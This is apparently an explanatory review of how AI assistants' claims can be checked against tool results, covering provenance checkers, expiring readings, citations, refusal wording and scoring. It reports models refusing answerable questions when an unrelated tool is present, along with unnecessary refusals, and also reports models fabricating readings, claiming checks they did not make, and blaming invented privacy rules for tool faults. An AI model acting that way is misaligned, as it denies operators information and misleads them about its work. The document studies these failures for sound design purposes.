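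An answer can also contain claims about the assistant's own work, such as "I checked host C". *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes code that compares such claims with the record of tool calls and their arguments. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also compares an assistant's text with its call records. In 60 test runs with deliberate faults, it caught 25 of 26 problems but raised a false alarm in 13 of the other 34 runs.

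### ProvenanceGuard: checking free text

Matching is harder when a tool returns prose, since a claim may use different words from its source. Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, describe a checker for this case that works with MCP tools. It proceeds as follows:

1. Rules split the answer into claims.
2. A small model converts each claim and each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The checker picks the source *s* with the largest cos(*q*, *r<sub>s</sub>*), where *q* is the claim's vector, *r<sub>s</sub>* is the average vector of the source's passages, and the cosine measures how closely the two align.
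3. Another model judges whether the text from that source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Code checks that the numbers, dates and identifiers in the claim also appear in the text.
4. A classifier combines these signals into a probability that the source supports the claim. The claim fails if the probability is below 0.65.
5. Code compares the chosen source with the one that the answer names or implies. For example, "According to PubMed, the patient has asthma" fails if the fact came from the patient's record.

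A single failed claim blocks the whole answer.

The test data came from 281 recorded runs of a medical assistant that could read patient records and search research literature. Human experts reviewed the labels for 361 claims from 40 runs held out of training. ProvenanceGuard blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but also 67 of the 222 supported ones. If these false alarms were independent, an answer with five supported claims would pass about 17% of the time (0.698⁵). The false alarms probably cluster in certain answers, so more of the other answers would pass.

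In the full set, ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 of the 281 answers. A repair step then revised them until all 173 passed the same checker. In 144 cases, it replaced whatever it couldn't verify with a cautious reply that asserted nothing. Such a system would make few unsupported claims, but would also leave out a lot of correct information.

It named the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one, though each claim had at most two candidates. On a harder set with many sources on the same topic, accuracy fell to 50.3%. Accuracy was 39.2% for claims where the wrong candidates included another patient's record on the same topic, the closest medical equivalent of confusing host B with host A.

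Alvarez and colleagues also inserted 50 false attributions, and ProvenanceGuard caught all of them. Each one swapped a patient's record with the medical literature, two sources that are easy to tell apart. But the readings for A and B come from the same tool, and ProvenanceGuard groups results by tool name if they have no source label, so it could treat both readings as one source that contains the 91% figure. Its other checks might still catch the error, but the 50 swaps don't test whether they would.

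Tracking sources did not clearly improve decisions about which claims to block. MiniCheck, an older checker that pools all the evidence, scored almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance. The splitting rules are also weak. Only 56.3% of the claims that matched a reference set and contained a value, such as a number or date, preserved that value exactly.

### Letting code write the numbers

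A checker for free text has to work out what each sentence refers to. Live readings usually arrive as labelled fields, so code can use the labels and skip most of this guesswork.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal, lets the model write the number but requires it to attach the identifier of a data record. The record holds the quantity, entity, time, value and unit. The program that displays the answer compares the number with the record and adds a "verified" mark if they match. Any other number appears without the mark. The model can't forge the mark by writing "verified", because only the display program can add it.

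The developer or data provider chooses how closely the numbers must match. The rule may require equality or allow rounding, so 6% can pass for a recorded 5.7%. It may also accept "about" with a value that differs from the recorded value *v*\* by at most

max(*δ*, *ρ*|*v*\*|),

where *δ* is a fixed margin and *ρ* is a proportion. With *δ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.05, "about 88%" would pass for a load of 91%, because the allowed difference is 4.55 points.

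This rule checks the number against its record but doesn't check the sentence around it. If the model writes "B is at 91%" and attaches host A's record, which also shows 91%, the number still gets the mark. An operator would have to open the record to notice that it's for the wrong host.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) goes further and doesn't let the model write numbers at all. It describes an assistant for the control room of an electricity transmission grid, which answers questions using past measurements and simulations of the Greek grid. The model chooses from nine approved tools. Code then checks the arguments, runs the tool and reduces the result to a few facts labelled F1, F2 and so on, each with its variable, unit, time and the tool call that produced it.

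In the server example, the model would write "Host A is at F1", and code would replace F1 with 91%. If the model types a number itself or uses a label that doesn't exist, code withholds the model's text and sends its own summary of the result. Every answer ends with a list of the facts it uses and a line naming the tool and its arguments. The model could still write "Host B is at F1", but the list would show that F1 is Host A's load.

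The researchers ran 118 tasks five times with a small model, Mistral-Nemo 12B. In all 331 replies that ended in an answer, every number came from tool results or from the checked arguments. The same was true of 796 answers in a comparison of four models. These checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to requests that typically took about two seconds.

They also tested what happens without each protection.

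| Version | Drafts that broke the rule on numbers | Answers with only supported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All protections | 2 of 132 | 132 of 132 |
| No final check of the draft | 2 of 132 | 131 of 132 |
| No summaries of tool results | 60 of 132 | 132 of 132 |
| Neither summaries nor final check | 60 of 132 | 123 of 132 |
| Whole control layer removed | Does not apply | 107 of 273 |

The final check made little difference when the model received short summaries, but more when it received raw results. The 39.2% in the last row (107 of 273) is less informative about the number rule, because that version also removed other controls, used a different prompt and covered more kinds of task. In that version, the model answered with invented values in all 30 runs where the requested data didn't exist.

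Even with every protection on, the model chose the wrong tool or argument in 11 of 310 ordinary requests. It picked a similar series five times (such as forecast generation instead of forecast load), the wrong hour three times, the wrong day twice and the wrong number of notifications once. Every number in those 11 answers came from a tool, so the number check passed them all. The labels make such errors visible, but Mylonas and colleagues have not yet tested whether operators notice them. The team plans to add code that prompts the user to choose whenever a request could refer to two easily confused series.

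This assistant can also detect some missing data. If a sensor reports every 15 minutes, a full day should contain 96 readings. Code compares the expected number with the number received, and if fewer than half arrived, it reports incomplete data instead of an answer. An error log has no expected number of entries, so this method would not detect that the count of 120 errors came from only half a log.

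### Deciding whether the evidence suits the claim

A correct number from a genuine record may still be the wrong evidence for a claim. In *REPORT-OPS*, Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that writes reports on supercomputers at NERSC, a US government computing centre. For each claim, code checks whether the record covers the right system, metric, unit and period, and whether its source is authoritative for that claim. For example, a staff discussion may help explain low usage, but it can't replace the reviewed monthly figure.

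Each required piece of evidence gets one of five labels: present, missing, invalid, conflicting or unavailable. "Missing" means that the search worked but found no suitable record, while "unavailable" means that the search failed. The system then answers, qualifies its answer or withholds the claim. If someone asks for the availability of the Perlmutter supercomputer in October 2023, the system should answer 98.3%, because a reviewed report gives that figure. If someone asks which user caused a particular outage, it should not name anyone, because the records identify only the type of faulty program.

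The researchers tested it with three models on 68 questions about a fixed set of records. Adding the evidence check raised the share of supported claims from 40.58% to 90.06%. The share of reports that two judging models accepted did not improve (70.42% without the check and 68.63% with it).

Thirteen of the questions called for a qualified answer or none. Even with the check, the system gave an unqualified answer to 76.92% of them on average, compared with 82.05% without it. This may be because it deleted unsupported claims but presented what was left as a complete answer. Failing to tell an operator that part of an answer is missing can be nearly as misleading as inventing that part.

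The same researchers wrote the evidence rules and the test questions from one centre's records, so the gain in supported claims may be smaller elsewhere. The system also did worse when a record was relevant but came from the wrong period. Only four questions tested this, but the problem matters for any assistant that reports live values.

### When a reading expires

A live reading can become wrong after the tool returns it but before the operator sees it. Code can calculate the reading's age by subtracting the measurement time from the current time, and reject the reading if it is older than a set limit. The calculation must use the measurement time rather than the tool's response time, because the tool may have returned a saved reading. If the payload has no measurement time, the reading's age is unknown.

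The right age limit for a reading depends on how fast the quantity can change. If a tank's temperature can change by at most 2 °C a minute and the operator needs it to within 5 °C, a reading expires after two and a half minutes. Readings from a disk that fills by 1% a day can have a much longer limit. A comparison such as "A is busier than B" also needs readings from about the same time.

Dokis, a software package for checking answers against retrieved documents, sorts claims by whether their support is fresh, stale or missing. An assistant could call the tool again when a reading is stale. If that call fails, it can still report that A's load was 91% at 14:32, as long as it doesn't present that figure as current.

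Expiry also applies to anything the assistant saves. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording when each stored item was created, what evidence supported it and whether later observations have replaced it. Otherwise an assistant could report the morning's load as current in the afternoon and cite its own notes as the source.

A reading with a recent timestamp may still be unsuitable for some questions. Konate and colleagues point out that a snapshot of the job queue can show how busy a supercomputer is now, but not how busy it was on average over the month.

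### What an operator can verify from a citation

A citation should link to a stored copy of the tool result, so the operator can check the value, host, unit and time in the assistant's statement against it. If the assistant reports a load of 91% and the link runs the query again, the operator will see the current load and can't tell whether the tool ever returned 91%.

The operator can't tell from that payload whether the sensor was working or whether the assistant ignored a conflicting result. A citation is also weak evidence for an explanation. "A is overloaded because of the backup job" may cite a real load reading and job record, but neither proves that the job caused the overload.

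A citation's reliability also depends on what produced it. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that software records as it runs, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the model declares in its own answer. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model can cite a source that doesn't support its claim. ARGUS relied on declared links. The control-room assistant's source line is stronger, because code writes it from the record of the tool call.

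The survey covers 71 works, whose methods range from simple logs to detailed graphs. A log lists events in order, an execution graph shows which steps depended on which results, and a claim-support graph links each statement to the evidence for or against it. More detailed logging can't produce a claim-support graph by itself. A log can prove that a tool returned 91% for host A, but deciding whether a sentence follows from that result takes a separate judgement.

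After an accident, investigators may also need to know that nobody has altered the log. The survey's descriptions of the monitoring systems mention no signatures or other protection against later changes, so investigators would have to trust whoever kept the log.

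## What should a refusal say, and what does it cost?

When no tool result supports a claim, the assistant has to put something in its place. A useful refusal covers what the operator asked for, what the assistant checked, what is missing and where to look next. For the three hosts in the earlier example, it could read:

> At 14:32, the load was 91% on host A and 34% on host B. The load tool returned no data for host C at 14:32 or on a second attempt at 14:33, so I have no figure for it. The monitoring dashboard shows when C last reported.

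Naming the hosts lets the operator notice if the assistant misread the question. The two call times show that the assistant looked, and save the operator from repeating the calls. The refusal covers only C, so the operator still gets the two readings that exist. The assistant doesn't explain the missing data, because "C is probably down" would be another claim without a tool result to support it.

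Code can fill in most of a refusal from the record of tool calls, and the suggested next step can come from a list the team maintains. If a model writes the whole refusal, it can invent the reason as easily as a tool result.

A test log from Opper, an AI software company, contains a refusal that gets most of this right. The user wanted flights from London to Paris for the next day, but the calendar, flight and web search tools had all failed after three retries each. The assistant named the three tools, declined to guess the date or the flights, and suggested comparison sites. It also said that the train is often faster and "competitively priced", but no tool had returned that claim, and the assistant didn't distinguish it from the rest of the reply.

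### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, whatever instructions the company deploying it has given. Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty and never create a false impression, even through technically true statements. They suggest that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but a silent failure often gives no such evidence.

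Askell and Carlsmith don't require Claude to explain why it is declining, so a bare "I can't help with that" could satisfy them. But an engineer couldn't tell from that reply whether to request a permission or repair a sensor. Whoever builds the assistant has to separately instruct it to give the reason.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule that fits the three hosts well. If the model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so explicitly and then try to follow the rest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The spec sets targets, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully meet them. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

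### Refusals that blame a rule

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, studied one kind of unfaithful refusal, in which the model blames a privacy or security rule when the real problem is a broken tool. The user then asks for permission, and the people who run the system see what looks like a careful assistant instead of a fault.

The experiment used 12 simulated business tools, such as `fetch_medical_record` and `get_inventory_status`, and 30 routine requests with fictional identifiers. Every call reported success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unexplained error code or a nearly empty record. Neither the tool descriptions nor the basic instructions mentioned privacy or permissions. Four models answered each request with each type of payload, for a total of 480 runs. Singh excluded 84 runs that ended in technical errors, many of which occurred because a Llama model kept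 retrying.

Singh then repeated the experiment with instructions that also told the model to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information.

| Model | Honest report | Fabrication | False reason | False reason with the privacy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
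| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| All | 43.2% | 56.6% | 0.25% | 3.95% |

The privacy text raised the number of false reasons from 1 in 396 replies to 15 in 380, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, and the other six concerned contracts, user profiles or staff records. Two medical requests, four payload types and four models allow at most 32 medical runs, so more than a quarter of those runs gave an invented rule as the reason. No replies involving financial or stock-level tools did so. An assistant for servers may therefore be at little risk of inventing a rule unless someone asks it about an access log or a payroll machine.

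None of the tools in the experiment ever returned good data, so a model that would have withheld a medical record even if the tool had worked would look the same in these results as one hiding a tool fault. The models are also old. But the single false reason in the first run is consistent with Sethi and colleagues' main test, where only one of 97 dishonest replies was a refusal with a false reason. Such refusals seem to be rare unless the instructions supply the wording for them.

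Singh's 56.6% figure for fabrication can't be compared with rates of invented readings, because it includes milder errors. Singh counts "there is no profile data available" as fabrication and "I was unable to retrieve the profile" as honest. The first is an error because it states a fact about the record based on a doubtful payload, but it is much milder than inventing a phone number.

Singh proposes simple code that flags a reply if the payload was empty or malformed and the text contains a term such as "privacy" or "not authorized". On the first set of replies it raised no false alarms, but it missed the only false reason, because that reason concerned the limits of the model's functions rather than a rule. A company with genuine privacy rules would have to adjust the list of terms. Writing the reason from the call record avoids both problems.

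### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and a refusal scores 0. If the assistant's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, *c* is 9 and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The threshold is 50% when *c* is 1 and 99% when *c* is 99. A team can estimate *c* from its own work. For example, if a correct reading saves an engineer five minutes and a wrong one wastes 45, *c* is 9.

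After a refusal, someone usually has to find the value by hand. If a refusal carries a penalty of *r*, the threshold for answering falls to (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*), which is 80% when *c* = 9 and *r* = 1.

Without a tool result, the rule leads to refusal for most live readings, as the strict design does. A model that guesses a CPU load to the nearest percent might be right one time in a hundred, so with *c* = 9 each guess would score about −8.9 on average.

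The rule and the requirement for a tool result conflict when one value is much more common than the others. Suppose a relief valve is closed 99% of the time. With *c* = 9, the rule would let the assistant report "closed" without checking. It would be wrong only when the valve was stuck open, which is when the operator most needs to know. The average chance of being right doesn't reflect this, so the rule can't replace the requirement. It is more useful once a tool has returned a result, for deciding whether doubtful evidence, such as a ten-minute-old reading, is good enough to report.

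The rule also depends on a trustworthy *p*. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Judging an old sensor value is a different task, so a team would have to check, for instance, whether about nine in ten of the answers its assistant rates at 90% are right.

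### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models score answers as Search-R1's training does, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This sets both *c* and the threshold for answering to zero. In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason models still invent answers after developers have trained them not to. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for errors.

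"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. A model that never bluffed would therefore score lower on most of these tests than an otherwise identical model that guessed whenever it was unsure. The paper argues that adding a few tests for fabrication won't change much while the main tests reward guessing.

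Search tools don't remove this incentive, because a guess after a failed search can still earn a point.

Scoring explains why fabrication survives the later stages of training. Its origin, according to Kalai and colleagues, lies in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their proof links writing to a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do this by accepting those above a certain probability. Its rate of errors when writing must then be at least about

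2 × (its rate of errors when judging),

minus two terms that are small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to judge and therefore hard to write correctly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

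Kalai and colleagues propose test instructions that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*, because a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. This is the rule above solved for *c*, and it gives a penalty of 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper misprints it as 2) and 9 at 90%. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider that impractical for general tests because the harm depends on how the model is used. A team with one assistant in one control room, however, can choose a penalty that fits its work.

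### Two numbers instead of one

Suppose operators ask *N* questions, the assistant answers *A* of them, and *W* of those answers are wrong. The share answered is *A*/*N*, and the error rate among answers is *W*/*A*. Here are two imaginary assistants, each asked 100 questions.

| | Eager assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 95 | 60 |
| Correct | 76 | 57 |
| Wrong | 19 | 3 |
| Error rate among answers | 20% | 5% |
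| Score with *c* = 1 | 57 | 54 |
| Score with *c* = 9 | −95 | 30 |

The eager assistant ranks first if we count only correct answers, 76 to 57, while the cautious one ranks first on error rate. But error rate alone would rank an assistant that answered one question correctly and refused the other 99 above both. With both numbers, readers can calculate the score for any *c*. The two assistants tie when *c* is about 1.2, so the eager one is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a right one.

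Neither number shows whether the refusals were justified. If the tools covered only the 60 questions that the cautious assistant answered, it made no false refusals. If they covered 95 questions, it made at least 35 false refusals.

*SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding assistants, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there was a clear safe way to finish the task. This rule changed the labels of 233 of 9,308 runs but barely changed the ranking of the 13 models. Overall, 12.5% of runs avoided harm only because the model gave up or refused unnecessarily.

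Anyone who counts false refusals needs to see the tool list. Sethi and colleagues attribute their judging model's mistaken labels to a missing tool description, without which it could not confirm that "my tool doesn't cover that" was true. They expect published rates of excessive refusal to change once judges receive this information. The judge also needs to be capable, and they dropped a second judging model because it never identified a refusal's reason as false.

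### A tool can stop a model from answering

Some refusals happen only because the assistant has a tool. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as the current weather in Paris. The other, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, was on the same subject, but the model could answer it and the tool couldn't. The researchers gave six models the second kind of question with and without the tool, and the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged using it.

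The last column shows the results after the researchers added an instruction that tools were optional and that the model should answer from its own knowledge if the tool didn't suit the question.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the unneeded tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
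| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Average | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 88.0% |

Flash-Lite lost three-quarters of its answers when a tool was available, even though it hardly ever called the tool. Without a tool, it correctly identified the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checked only for unwanted calls would have given Flash-Lite an excellent score. Llama failed differently, calling the unsuitable tool in 76% of cases.

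The losses were greatest when the tool's function was closest to the question. With a tool for definite integrals, which calculate a number, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals, which ask for a formula. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may discuss. Telling the models that tools are optional worked, which supports this conclusion, because an instruction would not restore knowledge that a model had lost.

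An earlier successful tool call in the same conversation did not reliably help. Of the 1,056 answers lost when the tool was added, 410 came back after such a call, but another 232 were lost only after the call. An operator could therefore get an explanation, ask for a reading, and then be refused when asking the first question again.

The instruction made some models do worse on the questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called it 72.4% of the time instead of 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Llama improved on these questions too, from 35.0% to 87.2%. All six models are behind today's best, and each question ran once per condition. The models also differed so much that it would be unwise to predict how a new one would behave.

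A more serious weakness for an operations assistant is that the instruction tells the model to answer from its own knowledge "rather than refusing" when no tool fits. If an operator asks for a pump's pressure and the only tool reads temperature, the model could follow the instruction by inventing a pressure. None of the experiment's questions needed live data that the tools couldn't provide, so it can't show how often this would happen.

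### May the assistant use its memory at all?

Designers disagree about whether an assistant may state facts without a tool result. A strict design requires a tool result for every factual statement, because an operator cannot verify claims drawn from a model's training. ARGUS's instructions follow this design. A more permissive design lets the model use general knowledge if the reply labels it as such. The prompts in Soni's benchmark were partly permissive. They required a tool for specific values and a direct answer for questions about concepts, but no label.

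Three questions about a pump show where the designs differ. In cavitation, vapour bubbles form where a liquid's pressure drops too low, then collapse and can damage the pump.

| Question | Strict design | General knowledge with a label |
|---|---|---|
| What is this pump's pressure? | Report the reading, or refuse | Report the reading, or refuse |
| What does cavitation mean? | Refuse, unless a document defines it | Explain it, labelled as general knowledge |
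| Is this pump cavitating? | Report the readings without a diagnosis, unless a tool or document supports one | Report the readings, then give a labelled interpretation |

A remembered number is no use in place of a live pressure reading, even if it is labelled as remembered, because the reading is specific to one pump at one moment. An assistant that is allowed to give labelled answers from memory might reply, "I have no reading, but pumps of this type usually run at about 6 bar". That may be true of most pumps, but an operator under stress could easily act on the 6 bar figure.

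Refusing to tell an operator what cavitation means withholds useful information and protects against little. The definition is the same for every pump, doesn't change during a shift and appears in any handbook. After a refusal, the operator will probably ask another chatbot that has no rules about tool results. Builders can avoid this by giving the assistant a searchable glossary or pump handbook, so that it can verify the definition. Somebody then has to maintain that source, and it won't contain every term a trainee asks about.

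The third question is the hardest because the answer mixes both kinds of statement. Suppose the tools return an inlet pressure of 0.25 bar and a water temperature of 60 °C. Water at that temperature boils at about 0.2 bar, so cavitation is a real possibility. The two readings come from the tools, but the boiling pressure comes from memory, and the conclusion depends on it. A single label on the whole reply would hide this, so each statement needs its own label. The boiling pressure could easily come from a tool too, since code can look it up in a table of water properties.

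Askell and Carlsmith discuss the general choice between firm rules and judgement. Firm rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, and they suit cases where errors are severe or a model's judgement may be unreliable. Judgement works better in situations that nobody foresaw. Firm rules suit questions about readings, equipment states and records, while definitions and explanations of how a pump works can mostly be left to judgement. Models that answered from memory after a failed search were wrong about as often as they were right, which is a good reason not to let them answer from memory beyond such general matters.

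The boundary could therefore run between statements about this plant and statements that hold for any plant. An instruction alone would not enforce this, but code can help. It can mark every sentence without a tool result as general knowledge, so that the model can't omit the label or label an invented reading as verified. It can also reject any such sentence that contains a number or the name of a piece of equipment. This would block the "about 6 bar" reply and allow the definition of cavitation, but it would also block some harmless facts, such as the boiling point of water at normal pressure.

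It is less certain whether operators would pay attention to the labels. The experiments by Sethi, Singh and Paturi and their colleagues scored text, and none of them showed a refusal or a label to a person who needed the answer. The engineers' ratings at Interop Tokyo measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether operators would pay attention either. A team could test its own labels by planting a few false statements among the labelled ones in a training exercise and counting how many the operators check before they act.
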